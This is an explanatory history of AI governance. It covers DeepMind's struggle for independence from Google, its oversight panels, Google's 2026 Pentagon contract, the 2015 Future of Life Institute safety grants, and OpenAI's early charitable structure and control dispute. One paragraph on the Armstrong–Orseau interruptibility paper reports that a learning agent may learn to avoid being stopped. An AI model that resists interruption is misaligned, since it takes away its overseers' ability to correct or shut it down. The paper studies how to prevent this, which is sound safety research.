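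Google's reason for refusing is known only second-hand. The Verge, summarizing Olson's report in *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, wrote that Google thought the nonprofit idea made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. This is a strong argument from the shareholders' point of view. Google had bought the company, covered its losses for seven years, and was now being asked to give it away and pay $15 billion as well. Google's directors would have had trouble explaining such a deal, given their fiduciary duty.

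Page's departure as chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, probably made agreement less likely. DeepMind had been relying on his goodwill, and Hodson called him the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss and a sympathiser at the highest level. Sundar Pichai replaced him in December 2019, before DeepMind had a signed contract. Hodson also reported that Alphabet's chief financial officer, Ruth Porat, had been paying attention to subsidiaries that lost money.

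DeepMind's statement to The Verge was much milder than Olson's report or Mallaby's book. A spokesperson said the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still enjoyed "operational autonomy". A company without shareholders would not have been within the Alphabet group in any ordinary sense, so either DeepMind was playing down the plans or the founders had by then given up the boldest of them.

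Olson also reported that the Advanced Technology Review Council, a Google committee made up mostly of senior executives, would now oversee DeepMind's work. Google had promised independent oversight when it bought the laboratory seven years earlier. Olson did not report what had become of the 2014 Ethics Board.

### A panel that worked in public

DeepMind did allow outsiders to examine one part of its business, the health division it set up under Suleyman in February 2016. The division developed Streams, an app to warn doctors when a patient's condition was getting worse. Because the app required confidential medical records, Suleyman created an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology, chaired by the former member of parliament Julian Huppert.

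The panel differed from the Ethics Board in almost every respect. DeepMind published the members' names, and the members could talk freely about what they found. They issued annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second, they raised the concern that DeepMind might come to hold excessive monopoly power over its hospital customers.

The panel had weak powers and could not prevent the division's biggest failure, because DeepMind had obtained about 1.6 million patient records from the Royal Free hospital trust in London before the panel started work. In July 2017 Britain's information commissioner found that the trust had broken data protection law by handing them over. The commissioner made the trust sign an undertaking to comply with the law, a step the panel had no power to take.

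According to several people who spoke to Hodson, panel member Mike Bracken resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Bracken had asked Suleyman to give members the powers of non-executive directors, who sit on a company's board, vote on its decisions and have legal duties. Suleyman reportedly scoffed, though DeepMind told Hodson it had "no recollection" of this.

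Huppert disagreed, arguing that the panel provided "more radical governance" than Bracken had in mind because its members owed the company no duty of confidentiality. His argument has some merit. Unlike non-executive directors, the panel's members had no vote, but they could speak publicly about what they learned, whereas directors usually have to keep boardroom discussions confidential. Publicity works well on a company that needs the trust of hospitals and patients, but much less well if the company can close the panel.

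Google announced a new health division in November 2018, and the public announcement that DeepMind's health team would join it followed five days later. DeepMind had told its partner hospitals only three days before the public announcement. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind maintained that this promise still held, because the contracts had not moved to Google and would move only with each hospital's consent.

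DeepMind gave an administrative reason for ending the panel. It said it had designed the panel for a British business, and that the structure was unlikely to suit the worldwide one Streams was about to join. This is plausible as far as it goes, since a panel of British experts on the NHS would have been an odd choice to supervise health products in the United States or India.

Critics thought Google had simply got rid of a nuisance. The legal scholar Julia Powles, who had studied the Royal Free deal, called the announcement "trust demolition". The timing partly supports them, because the panel disappeared just when the risk it was watching for, Google's involvement with patient data, became more serious. The administrative reason also did not require closing the panel, since Google could have kept it for the British hospitals and built another for the rest of the world.

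Nobody has produced evidence that Google closed the panel because of anything in its reports. Whatever Google's motive, the panel had no legal right to continue, so Google did not need a good reason to end it.

### What became of the military promise

The ban on military use outlasted the ethics board, at least in public. In 2018 DeepMind, Hassabis and the Google scientist Jeff Dean signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google published its AI principles the same year, after thousands of employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms.

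The 2014 condition applied to every military and intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, but not to Google's other technology. Google's principles applied to the whole company and left it free to sell other services to armed forces. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing agreement with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, writes that the project supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading arms manufacturers.

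In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, which made DeepMind's technology harder to tell apart from Google's. The combined unit, Google DeepMind, develops the Gemini models that the rest of the company relies on. If the 2014 condition still applied and covered Gemini, Google had promised not to sell its most important AI product to any army.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, but Turner notes that Hassabis later told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Hassabis may have meant a more general commitment to weighing benefits against harms.

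In 2026, Google's restraint was tested when the Pentagon pressed AI companies to permit any lawful use of their models. Google still showed signs of restraint in January and February. The Next Web reports that on 11 February it withdrew from a Pentagon competition to develop drone swarms. Google officially blamed a lack of resources, but according to records seen by Bloomberg, an internal ethics review came first. So an internal committee could apparently still stop a project, though Google did not want to give that as the reason.

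Turner tried to get a similar result for the larger contract. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight methods, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff gave it a first review, and Turner heard nothing more from the senior staff. On 27 April more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse classified military work. According to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026), the signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

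Google signed on the same day. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use Gemini for "any lawful governmental purpose" on classified work. Under one clause, Gemini is not meant for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision, and the Pentagon "should not" use it for either purpose. Another clause denies Google any right to control or veto lawful government decisions.

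Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thinks the first clause places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon, because "should not" is weaker than "shall not". He also reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that get in the way of a lawful purpose. Surveillance and autonomous targeting are both sometimes lawful. If Bullock is right, the 2014 condition now depends mostly on whether the Pentagon chooses to respect it.

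Google told its employees very little. The closest it came to an announcement was a note by Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, supporting what he called the consensus on lawful use of AI. Several competitors had accepted similar terms. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the US Department of War named Google as one of eight companies with agreements for classified networks. Anthropic had refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk.

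Some DeepMind staff in London responded by trying to form a union. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, calls this the first formal attempt to unionise at any leading AI laboratory and traces it to the change of principles in 2025. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. Turner left in June. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined to work on electricity grids, resigned in October. She told Biddle that she couldn't stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

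Dean left in August, and Google is investing in his new company. In an update to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner credited him with honouring the 2018 pledge. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Dean said publicly that he left to have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. He may have had both reasons.

### Would a stronger board have helped?

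Hassabis eventually decided that he had been asking for the wrong thing. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he said. He told Mallaby that he had first wanted to guarantee safety in a "trustless" way, through rules that would hold even if the people involved could not rely on one another. He then chose to put the same energy into building trust with Google's leaders, so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

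The SpaceX meeting gives this conclusion some support, though it is a convenient one for someone who lost a long negotiation and stayed. The board's members had conflicts of interest and could not agree on whether there was a danger, and a better legal document would not have fixed either problem. Independence would also have given Hassabis less influence. He would have controlled only his own laboratory while Google carried on with Google Brain, whereas since the merger in 2023 he has had a say in all of Google's most advanced AI work.

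DeepMind never tried the structures he dismissed. The ethics board met once, without clear powers. The 3-3-3 board and the global interest company got no further than term sheets. The health panel could publish but had no power to make decisions. In each case Google could refuse or stop taking part, and eventually it did. These failures are good evidence that a company will not readily give up control of something it owns, but we can learn little from them about how a board with real votes and a secure legal position would have behaved.

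Trust, on the other hand, has been tested. Kirsch calls the Pentagon contract "the litmus test of that bet", and Turner argues that Hassabis's role in Google's decisions should have produced at least one binding restriction. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have averted something worse, and the withdrawal from the drone competition suggests that internal objections sometimes influenced decisions. But Turner had spent months imagining the terms Google might accept, and he thought the final terms were close to the worst of them.

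Mowshowitz would have forgiven Hassabis for losing an argument with Pichai, who runs the company, but he objects to the claim that nothing had changed. Hassabis may instead have agreed with the new principles he put his name to in 2025. In that case, he had all the influence he wanted, and the ban ended because he no longer believed in it. That would be worse for the strategy of trust, because a promise that depends on one person's judgement lasts only until that person changes their mind.

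The 3-3-3 board might not have saved the ban either. If DeepMind's three directors had followed Hassabis and voted with Google's three, they would have had a majority without the outsiders. Such a board would have kept Google from acting alone, but to protect a particular promise, the founders would have needed a rule that the board could not easily change, such as a clause in the company's constitution requiring the outsiders' consent.

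In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory from California and reports directly to Pichai. Several engineers told Fortune that they feared the end of the old separation between the laboratory and its parent (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this and says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. The trust Hassabis spent years building was largely in him personally, and although he will still advise on long-term strategy, he no longer has day-to-day control of the laboratory.

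## Musk's 2015 donation and the first open grant competition

Musk, Ord and DeepMind's three founders attended a conference in Puerto Rico seven months before DeepMind's overseers met at SpaceX. The conference led to a $10 million gift from Musk, more than five times what the whole AI safety field had spent in 2014, and to the first open competition for research grants in the field.

The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a Boston-area charity concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded it in 2014 with Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. According to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), unpaid volunteers did almost all of its work, and Tallinn alone paid for the conference.

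### From the conference to the gift

Seventy-nine people met in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a speaker's remarks without permission. The organisers listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) include DeepMind's founders, Google research director Peter Norvig, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the sceptical AAAI panel six years earlier. On 4 January, Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks on whether an intelligence explosion was "science or fiction". Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg were on the panel that followed.

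Shortly afterwards the institute published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", along with a list of research priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute wrote that both documents reflected many of the views at the conference. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, which had more than 8,600 signatures by the end of the year. Its mild wording probably helped, since researchers could sign it without believing that AI might cause human extinction.

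Musk announced his gift on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015), the institute's announcement of the winners, also credits the letter with moving him to give. But Musk was already worried about AI when he invested in DeepMind, so the letter more likely persuaded him that enough respected researchers were now willing to do the work.

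### The rules of the competition

The institute planned to award about $6 million of Musk's money in the first round and keep $4 million for later. Applicants first had to send a summary of 300 to 500 words, a short budget and a CV by 1 March. They didn't need academic qualifications. According to *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015), the reviewers invited about the strongest quarter of the roughly 300 applicants to submit full proposals.

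Invited applicants had until 17 May to submit proposals of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a proposed research centre. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel ranked them in late June. On 1 July the institute named 37 winners, about one in eight of all applicants and about half of those who reached the second round.

Reviewers were to judge each project by its expected good effects per dollar, according to the call for proposals reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The call excluded work that would only make AI more capable. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition, compared such work to an engineer at a nuclear power plant trying to make the reactor more efficient, and safety research to another engineer trying to stop it blowing up (Vanian, 2015, *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer*).

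The institute also wanted research that no ordinary funder would support, and warned that a good candidate for one of its grants would generally be a poor candidate for the NSF. Applicants still had to satisfy mainstream experts.

Musk's terms made the budget hard to use. He let the institute spend only $2 million of his money in each of three years, and most applicants wanted equal sums each year. If the panel chose a one-year project costing $90,000, it would leave $90,000 unassigned in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, noticed this problem while deciding whether to contribute. It explained its decision in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

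Universities could take no more than 15% for overhead, the charge they add to a grant for buildings and administration. American universities often charge federal agencies more than 50%, so the cap sent more of Musk's money to research. But because of the cap, some applicants had to ask their employer for an exception, and they weren't sure when or whether to do so.

The call had advertised project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000. But after the first round, the institute told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, because its expert reviewers had recommended this. Of the 32 ordinary project grants, ten were for less than that, half were for $125,000 or less, and only one exceeded $300,000.

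Smaller grants let the institute support more people, which is useful in a new field, but they also made a 15-page proposal less worthwhile for a well-funded laboratory. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing. Those applicants stayed, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget pressure was partly responsible, and that it might help explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because deep learning produced most of the later progress in AI.

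### Who won and what they produced

The published list of awards adds up to about $6.7 million, although the institute has given totals of $7.1 million and $6.5 million in different places. The awards covered a wide range of work. Heather Roff at the University of Denver received $136,918 to study human control of autonomous weapons, and Michael Wellman at the University of Michigan received $200,000 to study how trading programs might destabilise financial markets. A summer programme for gifted high-school students received $88,050.

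By far the largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as a £1 million grant to the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. The grant supported technical work as well as policy. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind published a paper on "safely interruptible agents". A robot that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid being stopped if each interruption reduces its reward. Armstrong and Orseau worked out conditions under which interruptions would not distort what a system learned, and showed that one common learning method already met them.

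Stuart Russell at Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, won the largest ordinary project grant, $342,727. His team started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers someone's goal by watching what they do. In their 2016 version, a person and a robot play a cooperative game. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences, but only the person knows those preferences. They do best when the robot learns what the person wants and the person teaches it, even if that means the person behaves differently from usual. Russell and two colleagues also taught a graduate course on "human-compatible AI" in spring 2016.

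Owain Evans at Oxford received $227,212 to work on a weakness in the same approach. Most programs that infer preferences assume people choose well, so they might conclude that a procrastinator doesn't care about finishing the job. Evans and his colleagues built models that allowed for people's ignorance and inconsistency, and explained them in a free online textbook.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute won $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein. One result was Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", an alternative to the kind of maximiser in the paperclip story. A maximiser picks whichever action scores highest, however extreme it is. A quantilizer starts with a set of actions, such as those a person might ordinarily take, ranks them by score and chooses at random from the best few per cent. If it chooses from the top fraction *q*, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely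 as before. With *q* at 1%, a disastrous action that a person would take once in a million times would come up at most once in 10,000. This limits the danger only if the starting actions are reasonably safe, and it sacrifices some performance.

Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University received $200,000 to study "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers never thought to include. His team wanted AI to recognise unfamiliar situations, act cautiously and ask people for help. In 2016 it published a paper on how much data a program needs to detect rare anomalies. Dietterich was also president of the AAAI, and his presidential address in February 2016 was about making AI robust. The address was a visible change from the association's 2008 panel, though he might have given it without the grant.

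Even a small award could keep a project going. Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that $49,310 from the competition would pay for another year of work. Together with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, it was enough to fund one part-time researcher until September 2016 and leave a little for workshops and the website.

Many of the winners already knew the organisers. At least 13 of the 37 lead researchers had been at the Puerto Rico conference. Russell and Francesca Rossi, who won the two largest ordinary project grants, sat on the institute's scientific advisory board (Siegel 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). Dewey was a research fellow at Bostrom's institute while helping to run the competition. Tallinn had co-founded both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre that shared Bostrom's grant.

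The field was so small that an organiser could hardly have avoided such ties without excluding many of the best-qualified people. Most of the lead researchers had not been in Puerto Rico, which suggests that the competition also reached new people. But the institute kept its outside reviewers' names confidential, as scientific funders usually do, so outsiders cannot check how well it handled conflicts of interest.

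### What Open Philanthropy added

Open Philanthropy followed the competition from the start because it thought it might contribute funding. In about May 2015, it told the institute to expect at least $1 million. At the panel's meeting in June, Open Philanthropy's staff concentrated on the proposals that would be funded only if the budget was large enough, and decided that $1,186,000 would pay for all those the panel considered strongest.

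The relationship was awkward at times because the institute was sharing information with Open Philanthropy as a partner while also asking it for money. After the first round, the institute polled its reviewers and gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of how many high-quality proposals it had received. Open Philanthropy's staff read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than they had expected from the estimate, though they still thought the general standard was high.

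Open Philanthropy disclosed that it also had ties to the applicants. One applicant was a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and a friend of several staff members. MIRI submitted two proposals, and its former director, Muehlhauser, was by then working for GiveWell.

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviewed what the funder's money and staff had achieved after a year and a half. By then Open Philanthropy employed Dewey, who was assessing a competition he had helped to run. Future of Life Institute staff read the review before publication, but it is still unusually frank. Much of it concerns things that might have happened anyway.

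The clearest evidence of influence involves Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded Anthropic. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for advancing 11 proposals to the second round. Ten advanced, and Open Philanthropy believed, without being certain, that none of them would have done so without him. The panel eventually funded four of the ten and rejected four. The other two were either rejected or withdrawn.

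Four out of ten is not far below the second round's overall success rate of about half. The first-round reviewers had therefore almost rejected some proposals that were nearly as good as the ones they liked, although Amodei could argue for his choices again on the panel. The result also shows how much could depend on one well-informed reviewer.

Howie Lempel, Open Philanthropy's main contact with the institute, helped redesign the budgets of about ten projects, in some cases spreading the money over three years to fit Musk's terms. He also passed on applicants' complaints about unclear rules. Lempel thought the benefits justified the money but was less confident that they justified the substantial time he had spent.

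The review sorted many of the winners into groups by how useful they seemed and how likely they were to have gone ahead without the competition:

| Projects | Open Philanthropy's judgement in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened otherwise |
| 6 | Policy and strategy work it would probably not have funded; some might have happened anyway |
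| 8 | Run by people in effective altruism who would probably have done something similar anyway |
| 2 | Rationality training and a summer programme, both of which it later funded itself |

These groups include at most 29 of the 37 projects, so at least eight are not in any group. Only the 13 projects in the first two groups look like clear successes for an open competition, and Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It also avoided naming most of them to protect their reputations, which prevents anyone else from checking its opinions.

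### The price of an extra project

About eight of the 37 winners had been below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. After reading their first-year reports, it judged that six had gone fairly well and that two had made less progress than expected. Its $1,186,000 contribution works out to about $148,000 for each of the eight extra projects, or about $198,000 for each one that went fairly well. The first figure is close to the average for all 32 ordinary project grants, about $149,000.

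These sums depend on guesses about what the panel would have done with less money. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that the competition could have paid for the extra projects without its help. By 2017 it was less sure, and thought the panel might have funded some of them by cutting other grants. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for fewer than eight extra projects, and part of its money went to enlarging other projects.

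The number could also be higher. Open Philanthropy gave itself most of the credit for the four projects that Amodei had rescued, but did not say whether they were among the eight. If they were all different, its involvement led to 12 extra projects. Changing these assumptions moves the price a long way:

| Assumption | Extra projects | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| All four of Amodei's projects were additional to the eight | 12 | $99,000 |
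| The eight, as Open Philanthropy counted them | 8 | $148,000 |
| Only those of the eight that went fairly well | 6 | $198,000 |
| Half of the eight would have won grants anyway | 4 | $297,000 |

The published awards total about $480,000 less than Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution combined. Musk's yearly limit may explain the difference. If short projects left some of his money unused, Open Philanthropy was partly paying to get around his terms, which he could have relaxed without giving any more money.

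The claim that six projects went fairly well is also weak. It rests on the researchers' own reports after one year. The institute used the same reports to decide whether to renew their grants, so the researchers had a strong reason to sound successful. A year is also too short to tell whether research on future AI systems was useful.

Open Philanthropy would probably object to judging its grant by the cost per project, because it gave the money mainly to build the field. It wanted the first competition of its kind to go well, and feared that rejecting talented people might discourage them from working on AI safety. But nobody recorded how many rejected applicants gave up on the subject.

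### Papers, workshops and relabelled research

The institute told Open Philanthropy that the competition had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or taken part in. The workshop count therefore includes events that would have happened without the grants.

The first is doubtful too. The Future of Life Institute lists 43 publications from the programme, but they include a technical report by Bostrom, several MIRI working papers and a Reykjavik University report dated 2013, more than a year before Musk's gift. Even if every paper had been peer-reviewed, the total would not show how many the researchers wrote because of the grants.

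After the competition, Open Philanthropy became more worried that some researchers had described their existing plans as AI safety and then carried on as before. The Future of Life Institute had already called this "fishing for money" in its guide for applicants, *An International Request for Proposals*, and said that it would not fund such proposals or renew any it had funded by mistake.

The publication dates partly support the worry. Most of the projects began around September 2015, and by early 2016 grantees had five papers at the AAAI's main conference alone. Conferences accept submissions months in advance, so much of this work must have been under way before the money arrived. But academics often credit a new grant for research they had already started, and the grantees may still have used the rest of the money for something new.

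Stefano Ermon at Stanford received $250,000 to develop methods of estimating probabilities with guaranteed accuracy. A self-driving car, for example, must estimate how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road, and Ermon argued that existing methods couldn't rule out wildly wrong answers. Open Philanthropy considered the topic promising. But the resulting papers dealt with problems such as counting the solutions to a logical formula, which computer scientists also study for reasons unrelated to safety, so a reader can't tell from the papers whether the grant changed what Ermon's group did.

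There is better evidence that the publicity changed what other funders did. Partly because of the open letter, an NSF official consulted Russell on a call for research into AI systems that monitor themselves, and Russell argued for language similar to the institute's. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics had more influence over government research calls than it had thought. It also suspected a link with a Pentagon research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence of one. The letter seems to have influenced the NSF more than the grants did, and it cost far less.

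### The second round and the grantees' later work

In July 2018 the institute awarded another $2 million from Musk's original pledge, bringing the total awarded to about $8 million. Musk had by then given much more to OpenAI. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists ten grants ranging from $78,289 to $276,000 and averaging $200,000. The institute kept the two-stage process, the 15% cap and the warning against fishing for money.

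The main change was that every project now had to be relevant to AGI. The organisers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that many more groups and funders had entered AI safety since 2015, but most worked on problems with existing systems. One grant went to Allan Dafoe, then at Yale, for research on how to govern advanced AI. Another paid The Anh Han at Teesside University to model whether competing developers would keep a safety agreement. The narrower call was a sensible response to the field's growth. It may also have made it harder for researchers to relabel existing work, since fewer of them had work on AGI.

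Evans and Ermon won grants in both rounds. Evans received $452,212 for his two projects and later founded Truthful AI, a safety research group in Berkeley. With Evans, there is a fairly good case for crediting the competition, because its grants supported his work at Oxford for several years early in his career.

Paul Christiano became even better known, leading safety research at OpenAI and then founding the Alignment Research Center. But he had been doing this kind of work since at least MIRI's 2012 workshop, and his 2015 grant was only $50,000, so he would probably have had much the same career without it. Citation counts have a similar weakness, because a paper cited hundreds of times might have been written without the grant.

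The institute itself continued to depend on outside donors for a while, and Open Philanthropy gave it four general support grants totaling $626,000 between 2017 and 2020. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, endowed it with cryptocurrency valued at about $665 million, roughly a hundred times the total of the 2015 awards.

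## OpenAI as a charity and the grant that came with a board seat, 2015 to 2019

Five months after the Future of Life Institute named its grant winners, Musk backed a more ambitious project, a charity that would try to build AGI. On 11 December 2015, he and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced OpenAI and became its co-chairs. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever left Google to direct the research. Musk later sued OpenAI, and many of the founders' emails and private notes were made public in the case.

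### Why the founders chose a charity

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. He suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the researchers earned what they might at a start-up. A month later he proposed that five people decide how to use the technology when the right course wasn't obvious: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Open Philanthropy's funder Dustin Moskovitz, and himself. He also proposed giving the researchers shares in Y Combinator, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built, and Musk agreed to all of these proposals.

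By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk, who had attended the SpaceX meeting of DeepMind's overseers that August, wrote in an email that an ordinary company with a charity beside it would probably work better, and that the Y Combinator shares would confuse people's incentives. OpenAI (2024) published the email to show that he had questioned the nonprofit from the start. He had questioned it, but he then gave his money to the charity.

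The founders also hoped that charitable status would attract staff. In his draft of the announcement, Musk admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the best researchers would care more about the goal and the structure. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. The founding team's salaries rose from $175,000 to $275,000. OpenAI was competing with Google for the same few people from its first day, and its charitable mission only partly made up for the lower pay.

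Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to share less as the work came closer to success. Although the name suggested that OpenAI would publish everything, Sutskever said "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

### A billion dollars in pledges

OpenAI's announcement, which the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished, named nine donors, including Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Thiel and Amazon's cloud-computing business. According to the announcement, they had committed $1 billion in total, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years.

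Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them that this would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide. That promise explains why OpenAI (2025) could tell a court that Musk himself had pledged $1 billion, although the announcement credited the whole group.

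Donors gave far less than was announced. According to OpenAI (2024), the charity raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. TechStory reports that the news site TechCrunch used tax filings to count $133.2 million in donations up to 2021, about 13% of the sum announced. One of the nine named donors, Y Combinator's research charity, gave nothing.

Musk first claimed to have given OpenAI $100 million and later said it was around $50 million, according to the Tribune. TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him with certainty, partly because money can pass through other charities. In 2016, while the tax authorities were still processing OpenAI's application, the Musk Foundation gave $10 million to another young charity, which passed the same amount to OpenAI. At the 2026 trial, Musk put his total at $38 million, which PBS dates to between December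 2015 and May 2017. He also paid OpenAI's rent until 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which may explain some of the gap between his figure and OpenAI's.

Musk had reason to feel let down by the other donors. Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), record Musk's complaint that he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had paid nothing. If the 70% figure is right, OpenAI had received only about $54 million by then. But Musk had promised to fill this gap. He conceded in court that he had said he would commit up to a billion dollars, and explained that he stopped giving because he lost faith in the mission (*I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026)).

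### Open Philanthropy buys a seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million general support grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. This was sixty times its 2016 grant to MIRI, and more than four times what AI Impacts estimated the whole AI safety field had spent in 2016. Under the agreement, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance.

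OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that the money would probably do some good on its own, but that the case for the grant "hinges on" the partnership. If AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, the organisations that built it would have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. Open Philanthropy knew of two organisations that clearly fitted this description, OpenAI and DeepMind. Google already owned DeepMind, so a donor was unlikely to get a board seat there.

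Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He would argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) where it looked promising, and encourage study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy thought it too hard to plan ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship to be more useful than any particular project because the relationship could adapt to events.

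Open Philanthropy stated some reservations on its grant page. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, since safety might require keeping some breakthroughs secret. It no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but expected that others could arise. It also disliked providing too much of any organisation's income, because the organisation might then answer only to its funder. It was comfortable in this case because OpenAI had other large sources of money. Within about two months, Musk had made the last of his $38 million in donations.

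The page does not discuss whether giving $30 million to a laboratory whose main work was advancing AI might bring dangerous systems closer. This risk later became the critics' main complaint.

The grant page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI and DeepMind to be the two best candidates, so some of the advice may have come from the grantee's own employees. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations. Readers could use the disclosures to decide how much weight to give the reasoning, but the page doesn't explain what Open Philanthropy did to limit the effect of these ties on its decision.

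### The quarrel over control

OpenAI soon needed more money than its donors were likely to give. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He believed the hardware for AGI would ultimately cost less than $10 billion. Musk had already told Brockman that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. After OpenAI's program beat top players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2 in August, Musk wrote that it was time for the next step, and the founders began to negotiate over a for-profit company.

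Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the shares. On 13 September he proposed a board on which he would appoint four directors and the other three founders would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, when his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. But all but one of the existing directors had to approve each new member, so any two could block an appointment. With four of the first seven seats, Musk could have kept his majority indefinitely.

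His wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose two days later. On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been wrong to nearly accept the terms. They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and said Musk's own plan would let him become a dictator if he chose. They told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement, because his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns had kept them from raising the question of control sooner.

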